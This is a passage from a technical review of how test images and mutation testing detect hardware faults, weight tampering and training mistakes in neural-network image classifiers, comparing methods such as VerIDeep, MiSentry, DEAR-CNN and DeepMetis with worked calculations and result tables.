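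On average, a single training image covered 46% of the parameters in the MNIST network and 36% in the CIFAR-10 network, while random noise covered 13% and 12%. Twenty training images, each chosen in turn to add the most coverage, covered 82% of the CIFAR-10 network's parameters. Coverage then stalled, and about 8% of the parameters stayed inactive for the whole training set.

The researchers generated artificial images to cover the remaining parameters. They took the part of the network that no test had exercised and adjusted blank images by gradient descent until that part classified them correctly. Together, the two methods covered 92% of the parameters with 30 images.

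Luo and colleagues then made 10,000 altered copies of each network by adding Gaussian noise to parameters. Fifty tests that aimed to activate every parameter detected 96.1% of the altered MNIST networks and 95.2% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Tests that aimed to activate every unit detected 84.3% and 82.6%. These tests can miss a faulty weight because a weight connects two units. If one image activates the first unit and another image activates the second, both units count as covered, but the fault may not change the network's output for either image.

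Coverage does not measure how much a damaged parameter changes the output. A parameter counts as covered even if damage to it would change a score only in the sixth decimal place, which a tester who sees only labels or rounded scores would miss. A near-boundary image can turn a small effect into a new label, but it may leave many weights unused. Unused weights matter less for the errors that Liu and colleagues studied most, because those errors changed all the weights at once and an image had to respond to only some of them, but they make a single stuck cell harder to find.

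### Images built to be sensitive to the weights

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, optimise an image for the size of its response. Their setting is a customer who uploads a network to a cloud service and wants to know whether the service is still running the same weights. If the weights W change by a small amount ΔW, each output changes by approximately its gradient with respect to W times ΔW. The customer doesn't know ΔW, so He and colleagues look for the image with the largest gradient overall:

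v = argmaxₓ ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

Here f is the list of output probabilities, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the gradient entries. The search starts from an ordinary image and changes it step by step to increase this quantity, rather than the loss as in an adversarial attack. It stops before the image looks unnatural.

He and colleagues used only the weights of the last layer in this calculation, and for those weights the objective favours images near a boundary. Suppose only two labels are plausible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and let h be the list of activations entering the last layer. The quantity is then

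4 · p² · (1 − p)² · ‖h‖²

It is about 640 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. For a tie between all ten labels it would be 0.09 · ‖h‖², compared with 0.25 · ‖h‖² for a tie between two. The probabilities are therefore more sensitive at a two-way tie, so an image there is better if the tester compares probabilities. If the tester compares only the top label, an image tied between many labels is better because its top label is more likely to change.

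One sensitive image can still leave many units inactive, so He and colleagues generate a collection and select those that together activate the most units. These are some of their detection rates when the customer sees only the top label:

| Change to the network | One image | Two images | Three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger added to a face-recognition network | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
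| Traffic-sign network retrained to misread stop signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 network compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% |

For the traffic-sign network, two ordinary images detected only 10.6% of the changes. Compression was the hardest change to detect when the customer could see only one label, but a single sensitive image detected it every time if the customer could see the top three.

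He and colleagues report no false alarms, because an unchanged network on ordinary digital hardware gives the same answer every time. On an analog chip with random noise, an image almost on the boundary could change label from one run to the next without any new fault, so a tester would have to run the image more than once or allow for some variation. Hardware faults can also affect layers that the last-layer calculation ignores, so the rates in the table may not hold for such faults.

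### Hard images and single-bit faults

More recent work has tested undecided images on larger networks and on single-bit faults. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) flipped single bits in the 32-bit weights of several image classifiers. They injected about 16,640 faults per network and called a fault critical if it changed the label of at least one of the 10,000 test images. In a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, only 826 faults (about 5%) were critical.

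To find hard images, the researchers used EL2N, the length of the difference between the network's vector of probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true label and 0 for every other label. EL2N is 0 for a confident right answer, about 1.41 for a confident wrong one, and about 0.71 when the network is evenly split between the right label and one wrong label. The researchers selected images within 0.3 of the central value. This favours images near a boundary over confident mistakes, which can be as hard to change as confident right answers.

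| Network and dataset | Share of test images used | Critical faults found by hard images | Found by the same number of random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 822 of 826 | 496 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 891 of 894 | 510 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1,338 of 1,508 | 672 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 14.2% | 1,122 of 1,614 | 907 |
| ResNet18, MNIST | 0.3% | 581 of 581 | 483 |
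| LeNet, MNIST | 0.8% | 346 of 484 | 297 |

The ResNet18 result for CIFAR-10 held for other random lists of faults. The 211 selected images detected all but a handful of the critical faults each time, while random images detected about 60%. The selection used only one pass of the intact network over the test images, so every fault was unseen. Hard images were much less effective for MobileNetV2 and for LeNet on MNIST, where they missed about 30% of the critical faults.

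Random images do fairly well here because some single-bit faults change a weight enormously. Flipping the leading exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would disrupt the network's output for almost any image if the weight is used in the computation. Flipping its last bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) chooses which faults to simulate based on how the effect of a flip depends on the stored value, and needs on average 11 times fewer injections for weights. Near-boundary images make the most difference for faults between these extremes, which change some labels but not most.

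A similar selection rule works for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. El-Sayed and colleagues, whose method Porsia and colleagues describe, rank each input by

q = 1 / (n₁ − n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pulses from the output units for the top two labels. About 30 inputs detected all the critical faults, which they define as those that alter the network's response beyond a set tolerance.

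### Faults that the simulations leave out

Almost all of these results come from simulated changes to weights. Serlis, Xun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Structural Testing of a RRAM-based AI Accelerator Core* that test images rely on abstract and unrealistic fault models. They instead simulated broken and short-circuited connections inside one resistive-memory cell, with resistances from 10 ohms to 5 million ohms, and checked whether the digital output of the cell's column changed by at least one step.

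Whether a defect showed up depended on the input voltage, the stored weight and the neighbouring cells. Inputs that represented zero revealed fewer of the broken and bridged connections. Short circuits on the line that switches the cell on didn't change the output for any of the inputs tested. An image can reveal a defect only if the defect affects the network's calculation, so finding these short circuits would take a different kind of test.

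Digital chips also have faults that cannot be modeled as changes to the weights. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) gives the example of a flipped bit in a program counter, which makes a processor execute the wrong instruction. A brief electrical disturbance can corrupt the data moving through the chip at that moment. If the disturbance ends before the test image runs, even an image exactly on the decision boundary will give the correct result.

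## Do tests made for some faults detect others?

Coverage of the faults used to make test images is a poor predictor of how well the images will work on a real chip, so researchers also try the images on unseen faults. In many experiments, these are new random draws from the same fault model, so they differ from the old faults only in location, and the distribution D from the first section stays the same. A kind of fault that the fault model left out changes D and is much harder to detect.

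Test images optimised to detect a list of injected faults can overfit to that list, much as an adversarial example can overfit to its source model. Images near the decision boundary avoid part of this problem because a tester can select them using only the intact network.

### Images made from a list of faults

In *Compact Test Pattern Generation For Multiple Faults In Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Moussa, Hefenbrock and Tahoori compare only the network's top label, partly because a fault that never changes a label may not matter. They model a single fault by picking a random share of the weights and flipping a random share of the bits in each, so one fault can alter hundreds or thousands of weights at once.

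For an image x and a fault f, they calculate

o(x, f) = ‖softmax(Net(x)) − softmax(Net_f(x))‖²

where Net is the intact network, Net_f is the copy with the fault, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. The result is 0 if both networks give the same probabilities, and 2 if each is certain of a different label. The search then looks for the image with the largest difference on the fault where it does worst:

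x* = argmaxₓ min_f o(x, f)

This resembles the worst-case objective for attacking several source models, but it compares outputs instead of adding up losses. With ten labels, two networks that agree on the top label can differ by at most 0.9, which happens when one gives that label probability 1 and the other gives every label probability 0.1. An image whose smallest difference exceeds 0.9 therefore detects every fault on the list. A smaller difference can also be enough, because a fault can change the label of a nearly undecided network while barely changing its outputs. The objective favors images on which the faulty copy confidently gives another answer, so it doesn't specifically select for near-ties.

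One image rarely detects every fault, so the method works in a loop:

1. Generate a list of random faults.
2. Find the image with the largest worst-case difference over the faults on the list.
3. Remove every fault for which this image changes the label.
4. Repeat with the remaining faults until the list is empty.

Dropping the detected faults means that each new image targets those that earlier images missed. But a fault that never changes a label would stay on the list forever, and the smallest difference would be close to zero for every image, which gives the search little to improve. The loop finished in all nine experiments, after 6 to 127 rounds, which suggests that the faults were fairly severe.

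Moussa and colleagues tested a small fully connected network (MLP) and LeNet-5 on MNIST, and ConvNet-7 on CIFAR-10. After the images had detected every fault on the list, the researchers tried them on 1,000 new faults:

| Network | Weights altered, bits flipped in each | Faults on the list | Images | Unseen faults detected | Break-even agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 5%, 100% | 50 | 10 | 98.6% | 65% |
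| MLP | 10%, 70% | 100 | 9 | 98.7% | 62% |
| MLP | 10%, 50% | 150 | 13 | 98.2% | 73% |
| LeNet-5 | 5%, 100% | 50 | 4 | 97.8% | 39% |
| LeNet-5 | 10%, 70% | 150 | 24 | 98.6% | 84% |
| LeNet-5 | 10%, 50% | 200 | 31 | 98.7% | 87% |
| ConvNet-7 | 5%, 100% | 50 | 2 | 99.9% | 3% |
| ConvNet-7 | 10%, 70% | 100 | 10 | 99.8% | 54% |
| ConvNet-7 | 10%, 50% | 200 | 21 | 99.5% | 78% |

The last column is a threshold calculated from the other figures. If a faulty copy agrees with the intact network on a larger share of ordinary images than this threshold, ordinary images would do worse than the same number of optimised ones.

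### Would ordinary images do as well?

Suppose a faulty copy gives the same label as the intact network on a share a of ordinary images. If a tester picks n of them at random, the probability that they all miss the fault is

Pr[miss] = aⁿ

At 40% agreement, the probability that ten images all miss the fault is 0.0001. At 99% agreement, it is 0.90, and the tester would need 299 images for a 95% chance of detecting the fault. Ordinary images therefore detect severe damage to a network much more reliably than slight damage.

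The 1,000 unseen faults appear to come from the same fault model as the listed faults, with the same settings, and these settings are severe. If the weights are standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, flipping every bit turns a weight of 0.05 into about −90. If half the bits flip, each altered weight has an even chance of having its leading exponent bit flipped, which can make the weight extremely large. With 10% of the weights altered, that happens to the leading exponent bit in about one in twenty of all weights. Moussa and colleagues report that flipping half the bits in only 5% of the weights can significantly lower ConvNet-7's accuracy.

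If the faulty copies can only guess among ten labels, they agree with the intact network about 10% of the time. Ordinary images would then do at least as well as the optimised ones in eight of the nine experiments. The exception is ConvNet-7 with two images, where the optimised images would still do better. A copy that gives every image the same label is even easier to detect, because two ordinary images with different correct labels are enough.

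The experiment did not include ordinary images, so the high coverage doesn't show that optimisation was necessary. The break-even figures also assume that every copy has the same level of agreement with the intact network. If half the copies had severe faults and agreed on 40% of images, and the other half had mild faults and agreed on 99%, the average agreement would be 69.5%. Ten ordinary images would detect 97% of the faults if every copy had that average agreement. With the split, they would detect about 55%, including nearly all of the severe faults but only a tenth of the mild ones. The mildest faults on a list therefore largely determine how hard the list is to cover.

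Moussa and colleagues call the coverage of unseen faults an estimate of the coverage to expect in the field. That holds if real chips fail as their fault model describes, with many flipped bits in at least 5% of the weights. The estimate may not apply to a chip with one stuck memory cell, which is a very different fault.

A related experiment does have a baseline. Moussa, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Test Pattern Generation and Compaction for Deep Neural Networks*, simulated units or whole convolutional channels whose output is stuck at a fixed value. They optimised one image for each fault, then compared these images with FGSM images and with random images, which may have been noise rather than pictures from the dataset. These are the shares of images whose label changed:

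| Fault | Random | FGSM | Optimised | Reduction in number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one unit stuck at 0 | 15% | 20% | 95% | 6.3 times |
| MLP, 10% of units stuck at 0 | 20% | 20% | 90% | 3.0 times |
| CNN, one fully connected unit stuck at 3 | 0% | 25% | 100% | 6.6 times |
| CNN, 10% of fully connected units stuck at 6 | 20% | 20% | 100% | 5.3 times |
| CNN, one convolutional channel stuck at 6 | 66% | 88% | 100% | 15.5 times |
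| CNN, about 6% of channels stuck at 0 | 19% | 19% | 88% | 2.6 times |

(The CNN is a convolutional network for CIFAR-10.)

Optimisation clearly helped here, except perhaps for the channel stuck at 6, which random images also detected most of the time. But each optimised image was tested only on the fault it was made for. The other experiment included unseen faults but had no baseline.

The last column gives some direct evidence that images made for one fault can detect others. The researchers removed redundant images while keeping the same coverage. For single units stuck at 3, which the random images never detected, this reduced the number of images by a factor of 6.6. Each remaining image therefore covered six or seven faults on average, although it was made for only one. All of these faults were of the same kind and in the same part of the network.

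### Copies damaged by an attacker

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker who can change stored bits uses gradients to find the few that do the most harm, rather than choosing them at random. *NNTesting* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits.

They used this attack to make 1,000 faulty copies of each of several networks, then used these known copies to build test images. They altered ordinary images by following gradients until the intact network and a faulty copy labeled them differently. This produced thousands of images, or more than a hundred thousand for some networks. They then discarded images as long as the remaining ones still distinguished the known copies equally well. On LeNet-5, for example, about 300 to 400 images remained, and the two copies in all but roughly 600 of the 499,500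 possible pairs gave different answers on at least one of them.

For each of 3,000 unseen copies, the researchers then compared its labels on the test images with the recorded labels of the known copies. They used the known copies with the most similar labels to identify bits that might have flipped. They restored those bits one at a time and checked the effect on a small set of validation images.

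The success rate on unseen copies was between 69% and 95%, depending on the network. The highest figure most likely measures repair, although the abstract calls it a detection rate. Wang and colleagues call detection "straightforward" because accuracy falls so much, and say the defender's goal is to locate and fix the flipped bits. They also list the success rates beside the number of repair attempts.

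The LeNet-5 results also suggest that the success rate measures how often the images identify the flipped bits, rather than how often they detect damage. Six methods of making images produced final sets of 268 to 585 images, yet all had the same success rate, 85.96%. A detection rate would probably vary a little between such different sets. The rates would be identical if success depended only on whether the known copies included the bits flipped in the unseen one. The same images may therefore detect far more than 86% of the damaged copies, even where they can't identify what to repair.

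Wang and colleagues expect their images to work against other attack algorithms, because any attacker should look for the same vulnerable weights. Their experiments don't test this, because the same algorithm produced both the known and the unseen copies. That algorithm flipped only the most significant bits of weights, mostly in a few layers. An attacker who wanted less obvious damage could flip other bits.

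### How coverage depends on the fault

Coverage can vary widely even within one kind of fault. Porsia and colleagues describe a test by Kundu and Basu, who used a generative network to make 30 images for LeNet-5. The images detected 40% of faulty copies when 0.025% of the 8-bit weights had a flipped leading bit, and 100% when 0.4% did. The second fault rate is 16 times the first, so if groups of flipped bits escape detection independently, the chance of missing all of them falls from 0.6 to 0.6¹⁶, or about 0.0003. The rise to 100% would therefore be expected from the larger number of faults, even if the images were no more sensitive to each one.

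The position of the faulty bit matters too. Chaudhuri and colleagues, whose 2023 method Porsia and colleagues also describe, tested a grid of arithmetic units running LeNet-5. They simulated stuck-at faults on the lines that carry products and partial sums in ten randomly chosen units. They searched for test images using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each image to try from a statistical model of how good the possible images are. The search maximised the average loss between the outputs of the intact accelerator and those of the faulty versions. Like Moussa's method, it dropped detected faults before making another image.

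This method detected 90% of faults in the sign and exponent bits of 32-bit numbers with 10 or 11 images, and 87% of such faults in 16-bit numbers with 7 to 9 images. But it detected only 30% of faults in the mantissa, the bits that hold a number's digits. Changing even the first mantissa bit alters a number by at most half its size, and changing later bits alters it far less. A tester who compares labels will usually miss changes that small unless the image is close to a decision boundary.

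The choice of faults can thus change the headline figure. A standard 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. If every position were equally likely to fail, overall coverage would be

(9 × 90% + 23 × 30%) / 32 ≈ 47%

According to Porsia and colleagues, Turco and colleagues reported better results for small faults in 2023. They flipped sign and mantissa bits in the weights of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-161, choosing these bits because faults there rarely affect the answer. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selected and altered images, scoring them by the share of injected faults whose effect reached the network's output. Sets of 50 images detected more than 75% of the faults.

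This doesn't show that evolved images are more than twice as good as those of Chaudhuri and colleagues. Turco and colleagues compared output scores, which can change while the label stays the same, and they put the faults in weights rather than arithmetic units. The 75% also seems to refer to the kind of faults that guided the search, so it isn't evidence about other kinds.

Some faults are harder to detect than others, even with methods that use no fault list. In 2022, Ahmed and Tahoori chose as tests the training images whose loss changed most as the network learned. They reached 100% coverage on three kinds of network, but needed at least 16 images to detect drifting weights and at least 64 to detect permanent faults.

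A tester can also make coverage more even by changing the network. Chen and Chakrabarty put a watermark on 10,000 images and trained the network to overfit to them, so that its answers on those images were very sensitive to changes in its weights. Stuck cells then caused relative drops in accuracy on the watermarked images of 72% for AlexNet and 89% for VGG-16. Open or shorted cells caused relative drops of 78% and 89%, so the two kinds of fault had similar effects. However, the owner has to retrain the network before using it.

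### Rewarding images that detect several kinds of fault

The sensitivity score of Meng and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is the share of faulty copies on which an image's label changes. To choose images that work for several kinds of fault, they calculate this sensitivity S_f separately for each kind f and combine the results:

General Score = Σ_f S_f − σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the sensitivities, so the score penalises an image that detects one kind of fault well and another badly. An image that detects half of the faults of each of two kinds scores 1.0, while an image that detects 90% of one kind and 10% of the other has the same average but scores 0.6.

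Porsia and colleagues report that 20 images chosen by this score missed very few faulty copies, even when only 0.01% of the weights had faults. The faults were random bit-flips and Gaussian noise in two CIFAR-10 networks. The score seems to have used these same kinds of fault, so the result shows that one small set of images can detect several known kinds but doesn't show that it can detect a new one.

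Scoring images one at a time can also produce a poor set. Suppose one image detects 90% of bit-flips and 10% of noise faults, and a second does the reverse. If the images miss faults independently, the pair detects 91% of each kind. Two images that each detect 50% of both kinds together detect only 75%, but they get higher General Scores. A loop that drops faults already detected is better at finding complementary images.

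MiSentry, which Chaoxiang He and colleagues published in 2024, lets a customer check that a cloud service is still running the original network, as *VerIDeep* does. It optimises images over a collection of altered models to find ones on which those models give different answers from the original. It also keeps each image's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network's prediction is, within the range found for ordinary images, so that the service cannot easily recognise the test.

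Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, rebuilt MiSentry with 12 altered models for each network, then tested it on six kinds of change to the weights. They used three architectures on three datasets and made five altered versions of each network for every kind of change. They also tested IBSF, a method that uses only the intact network and looks for images on which several labels nearly tie. These are the average shares of images whose label changed:

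| Change to the network | Ordinary images | MiSentry | IBSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned slightly | 0.2% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Retrained to mislabel one chosen image | 0.9% | 4.5% | 13.2% |
| Hidden trigger added | 6.4% | 38.7% | 76.3% |
| Up to five bits flipped by an attacker | 2.3% | 10.0% | 47.2% |
| Weights rounded to 4–8 bits | 21.1% | 43.0% | 61.0% |
| 5–40% of weights removed | 11.6% | 28.1% | 61.4% |

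MiSentry's images were two to six times as sensitive as ordinary ones to every kind of change, so the method works for more than one kind. But their sensitivity ranged from 0.5% to 43%, depending on the change. By the formula above, a 95% chance of detection would take at least six images for rounded weights, 29 for flipped bits and 598 for the fine-tuned last layer. More would be needed if some altered versions were harder to detect than others.

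Some of this variation comes from how severe the change is rather than what kind it is. Hoque and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the last layer as soon as the prediction for a test input changed. For their bit-flip attack, they preferred bits that altered few answers, whereas the attack in *NNTesting* was destructive. The two studies' "bit-flip" results are therefore for very different faults.

Hoque and colleagues don't specify which kinds of change their 12 models for MiSentry represented, so even the low figure for fine-tuning may be for a kind the method had already used. A clearer experiment would leave out one kind of change at a time when making the images, then test on that kind, as leave-one-out tests on mutants do.

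IBSF did better than MiSentry in every row without using any altered models. MiSentry's entropy limit excludes the images with the most uncertain predictions, which may explain part of the difference. On one network, loosening that limit to the full entropy range of ordinary images raised the average share of changed labels only from 24.0% to 26.8%, but even that range may exclude the near-ties that IBSF targets. For a hardware tester, who doesn't need to disguise the images, images close to a decision boundary seem more useful than images trained on a small collection of faults.

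Images made sensitive to the wrong part of the network can detect a fault less often than ordinary images do. Hoque and colleagues also tested the *VerIDeep* method, which makes images sensitive to the last layer's weights. Its images changed label 18.9% of the time when an attacker had retrained the network to mislabel one chosen image, but only 0.03% of the time under the bit-flip attack, compared with 2.3% for ordinary images. Their labels also almost never changed after slight fine-tuning of the last layer. A high gradient for some weights does not guarantee that changing those weights will change the image's label, especially if the image is far from a decision boundary.

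### A new network on the same chip

The owner of a chip may replace its neural network many times without changing the hardware. After each replacement, every test image needs a new reference output, because the new weights θ′ can produce different scores for it. An image near the old network's decision boundary may also be far from the new network's boundary.

Ruospo and colleagues designed images for a graphics processor by matching the pixel values to the network's first-layer weights, so these images depend more directly on the network.

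If a multiplier receives a weight of 5 and an input of 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the test would detect a fault that left any of the four lowest output lines stuck at 0. If an update changes the weight to 4, the same input gives 12, or 1100. The two lowest lines should now carry 0, so the test can no longer detect whether they are stuck there.

Porsia and colleagues report that a similar set of eight images for DenseNet-121 reached 95.46% coverage, close to the 94.74% for ResNet-20. Each self-test took less than a millisecond. Engineers can therefore build a new set for another network with about the same success, but because each network had its own images, the results don't show whether those for ResNet-20 would work with the weights of DenseNet-121. A first-layer test should keep its coverage when later layers are updated, but if the first layer changes, engineers would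 need to check the test again and perhaps make new images.

*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, by contrast, keeps the inputs fixed. The hardware is a grid of arithmetic units for networks in which most weights are zero. It stores only the non-zero weights in each group of four and their positions. A network is usually too large to fit in the grid, so the grid loads the weights in blocks called tiles. After loading each tile, it runs four short tests on the weights already in place.

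The first test feeds in ones, so each column adds up its weights, and the result should match a stored sum V. The second feeds in minus ones and subtracts one more, which gives −V − 1. In the standard binary format for signed numbers, this is V with every bit flipped. If V is 0101, for example, the second result is 1010. Each output line therefore carries a 0 in one test and a 1 in the other, so a line stuck at either value gives a wrong result in one of them. The third test feeds in the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to check that each weight multiplies the input in the right position. The fourth uses the same values to check the registers that carry inputs across the grid.

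New weights help this test because they exercise different parts of the hardware. Suppose the lowest bit of a weight register is stuck at 0. A weight of 6 (110 in binary) is stored correctly, so the sum and the network's calculation are both right. When the next tile puts a weight of 7 (111) in that register, the hardware reads it as 6, and the column's sum is one too low.

Simulations of every single stuck-at fault in the grid showed coverage rising as the network's layers passed through:

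| Network | Final coverage | Layer after which coverage barely rose |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2% | 7th of 49 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.3% | 2nd of 120 |
| VGG16 | 94.1% | 5th of 13 |

The final coverage is almost the same for all three networks, although their weights are unrelated. This is better evidence than the results for image test libraries that a hardware test can still work when the network changes, because the four input vectors stayed the same and only the stored sums had to change. Most of the missed faults were on untested paths inside the multipliers.

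A pass applies only to the tile currently in the grid, so the hardware has to repeat the test whenever it loads new weights. According to *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, a pass means with very high certainty that no fault will affect the output while that tile is in use. This may be somewhat optimistic, because real inputs take many more values than the test vectors and could activate some of the untested paths in the multipliers. Repeating the test added 0.5% to 2% to the running time, and the extra circuitry took up 3% of the grid's area.

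In analog chips too, the stored weights can affect whether a test detects a defect. In the resistive-memory cell that Serlis and colleagues simulated, a broken connection on one input line was much harder to detect when the stored weight was −1, probably because the affected half of the cell then carried little current anyway. A defect can therefore go undetected when the chip is tested with one network's weights and cause errors when another network's weights are loaded.

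## Faults put into training and code

A hardware fault damages a network after training, whereas a programmer's mistake, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate, changes the weights that training produces. There may be no correct copy to compare those weights with. Researchers use mutation testing, a method from software engineering, to find out whether a set of test inputs would expose such mistakes. A tool makes many slightly altered versions of a program, called mutants, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. A test "kills" a mutant if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it.

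For a classifier, an input x with correct label y kills a mutant with weights θ′ if

f(x; θ) = y and f(x; θ′) ≠ y

This rule is stricter than the one for hardware tests that compare labels, because the original network must classify the input correctly. An adversarial example that fools the original network therefore can't kill a mutant.

### Before or after training

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed two ways of making mutants. A tool can change the training data or the training program and retrain the network, or it can edit the weights or layers of a trained network. Ma and colleagues intended these changes to measure the quality of test data, not to imitate human mistakes. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) instead took its mutations from studies of real faults. It can make 24 kinds of change, all of them before training.

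Most of these changes leave the architecture alone:

| What the tool changes | Examples | Effect on the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Wrong labels, missing examples, added noise | None |
| Training settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, loss function, starting weights | None |
| Activation functions | One replaced, removed or added | Same layers and connections, but some units compute a different function |
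| Layers | One removed, added or duplicated | Changed |
| Trained weights | Random noise, shuffled weights | None |

Editing a trained network takes far less computation than training a new one. However, *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that mutants made by editing are often unstable, meaning the same kind of edit gives different results on different trained copies.

### Telling a fault from a new seed

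A retrained mutant differs from the original partly because of the fault and partly because training is random. A new seed alone changes some answers, so one wrong answer from one mutant is weak evidence that the fault caused the error.

The DeepMutation results show how large this problem can be. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 78.3% of test images correctly. On a test sample balanced across classes, its retrained mutants mislabelled an average of 17.2% of the images that the original had got right. But a fault-free copy with the same accuracy would mislabel about 22% of all test images, including some that the original got right. Without the same figure for fault-free copies, it is impossible to tell how much of the 17.2% comes from the faults.

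Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, therefore proposed comparing groups of networks. They train the original 20 times and the mutant 20 times, then measure the accuracy of all 40 networks on the same test set. The test set kills the mutant if the two groups differ significantly (p < 0.05) and the effect size is not negligible. A common measure of effect size is Cohen's d:

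d = (average accuracy of originals − average accuracy of mutants) / s

where s is the typical spread between training runs. Suppose the originals average 99.1% and the mutants 99.0%. If runs vary by about 0.1 points, d is 1, and a standard t-test on 20 runs each gives p ≈ 0.003. If runs vary by 0.4 points, d is 0.25 and p is above 0.4, so the same drop in accuracy is no evidence of a fault.

Statistical killing shows that a mistake tends to make networks worse on a given test set, but a tester may still be unable to recognise a single faulty network. Even with an effect size of d = 1, a single mutant would be more accurate than a single original about a quarter of the time, if accuracies are normally distributed.

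### Searching for inputs that kill mutants

Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) built *DEEPMETIS*, a tool that generates new inputs to kill the mutants an existing test set misses. They tried it on a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits and on a network that predicts gaze direction from an eye image and the head angle. A gaze error of more than 5 degrees counts as a failure.

The standard test sets were too good for this experiment, with mutation scores of 100% for digits and 92.5% for gaze. The researchers weakened the digit set by removing every image on which the network was less than fully confident, which left 4,813 of the 10,000. This fits the hardware-fault results, where the images on which the intact network was least confident were the most sensitive. For gaze, they kept 4,000 images, removing those on which the original network's loss varied least between training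 runs.

They then used DeepCrime to make mutants that the weakened test sets could not kill. For faults of adjustable strength, such as the share of training data removed, DeepCrime searches for the mildest version that the test set kills, and DeepMetis starts from a slightly milder one. Some mutants may behave so much like the original that no input can kill them. The researchers therefore discarded any mutant that the training data didn't kill either, which removed 52 of the 71 surviving digit mutants and 28 of the 38 gaze mutants.

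DeepMetis starts from training images that the original handles correctly and changes them by evolutionary search. It doesn't alter pixels directly. For digits, it moves points on the curves that make up the figure. For eyes, it varies settings such as head angle and lighting in the program that draws them. It gives each candidate x the score

F(x) = Σⱼ e(x, mⱼ)

summed over several retrained instances m₁, m₂, … of the same mutant. For a digit, e is −1 if the instance gives a wrong label. Otherwise it is the confidence in the correct label minus the highest confidence in any other label. The search looks for low scores. For example, an image that fools three of five instances, and that the other two classify correctly by margins of 0.4 and 0.2, scores −2.4. A second objective rewards images that differ from those already found.

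The tool saves an image if the original model gets it right and at least one mutant instance gets it wrong. A new random seed alone could cause that difference. However, the search replaces images with similar ones that score better, and the researchers judged the final test sets by statistical killing.

These are the average killing scores over all mutants and ten searches for each:

| Test set | Digits | Gaze |
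|---|---|---|
| Weakened set | 2% | 29% |
| With inputs from a search on 1 mutant instance | 86% | 40% |
| 5 instances | 89% | 68% |
| 10 instances | 89% | 68% |
| 20 instances | 87% | 63% |

For faults of adjustable strength, the score is the share of the killable range that the test set covers. For example, the tool can remove at most 99% of the data. If the training data kill every mutant with at least 10% removed, and the test set kills only those with at least 25% removed, the score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 10), or 83%. For other faults, the score is the share of searches that killed the mutant.

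On the gaze task, more than four fifths of the improvement from using five instances instead of one came from four mutants that a search on one instance never killed. One had an extra activation function, two had an added weight penalty, and one had different starting weights. With five instances, 40% to 90% of searches killed them. Riccio and colleagues think a single instance gives the search too little guidance. The inputs may also have overfitted to that instance's weights, as attacks on a single source model often do. On the digit task, one instance was nearly enough, so the need for several depends on the task.

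Riccio and colleagues also tested DeepJanus, a tool that looks for inputs close to the point where the original network's behaviour changes, without using any mutants. Eight of its images raised the digit score from 2% to 61%, compared with 89% for an average of 19 DeepMetis images. On the gaze task, it raised the score only from 29% to 33%. Using the mutants therefore helped, though part of DeepMetis's advantage may come from its larger number of inputs.

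### Mutants the search had not seen

The researchers also tested whether these inputs kill mutants with other kinds of fault. For each of 23 mutants, they added to the weakened test set only inputs made for kinds of fault different from the mutant's own. If the mutant had a changed loss function, for example, they left out all inputs made for changed loss functions. They repeated this with the inputs from each of ten searches.

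The enlarged test sets killed the unseen mutant in 82% of cases, or 90% on digits and 71% on gaze. Fifteen of the 23 mutants died every time. These are the other eight:

| Unseen mutant | Network | Killed in |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights drawn from a different random distribution | Digits | 1 of 10 |
| Activation function removed | Digits | 8 of 10 |
| Weight penalty added | Digits | 8 of 10 |
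| 46% of training data removed | Gaze | 1 of 10 |
| Number of passes through the data changed to 32 | Gaze | 3 of 10 |
| Weight penalty added | Gaze | 5 of 10 |
| Activation function added | Gaze | 6 of 10 |
| Starting weights all set to one | Gaze | 6 of 10 |

The three worst failures probably have different causes. Riccio and colleagues describe the digit mutant with different random starting weights as almost equivalent to the original. Training probably erases most of the difference between two random starts and leaves something close to an ordinary retrained copy. The mutant with a changed number of passes seems hard to kill with any input, because even inputs made for that kind of fault raised its score only from 70% to 72%.

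Inputs made for other faults more clearly failed to carry over to the data-removal mutant. Inputs made for a very similar mutant raised its score from 67% to 87%, so useful inputs existed, but searches aimed at other faults seldom found them. This may be because removing data at random, which doesn't teach the network anything false, only makes it slightly worse in places that other faults don't affect.

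The good results do not depend on changes to the architecture. None of the 23 mutants had a layer added or removed, and only five had a changed activation function. The test sets killed those five in 88% of cases and the other 18 in 80%.

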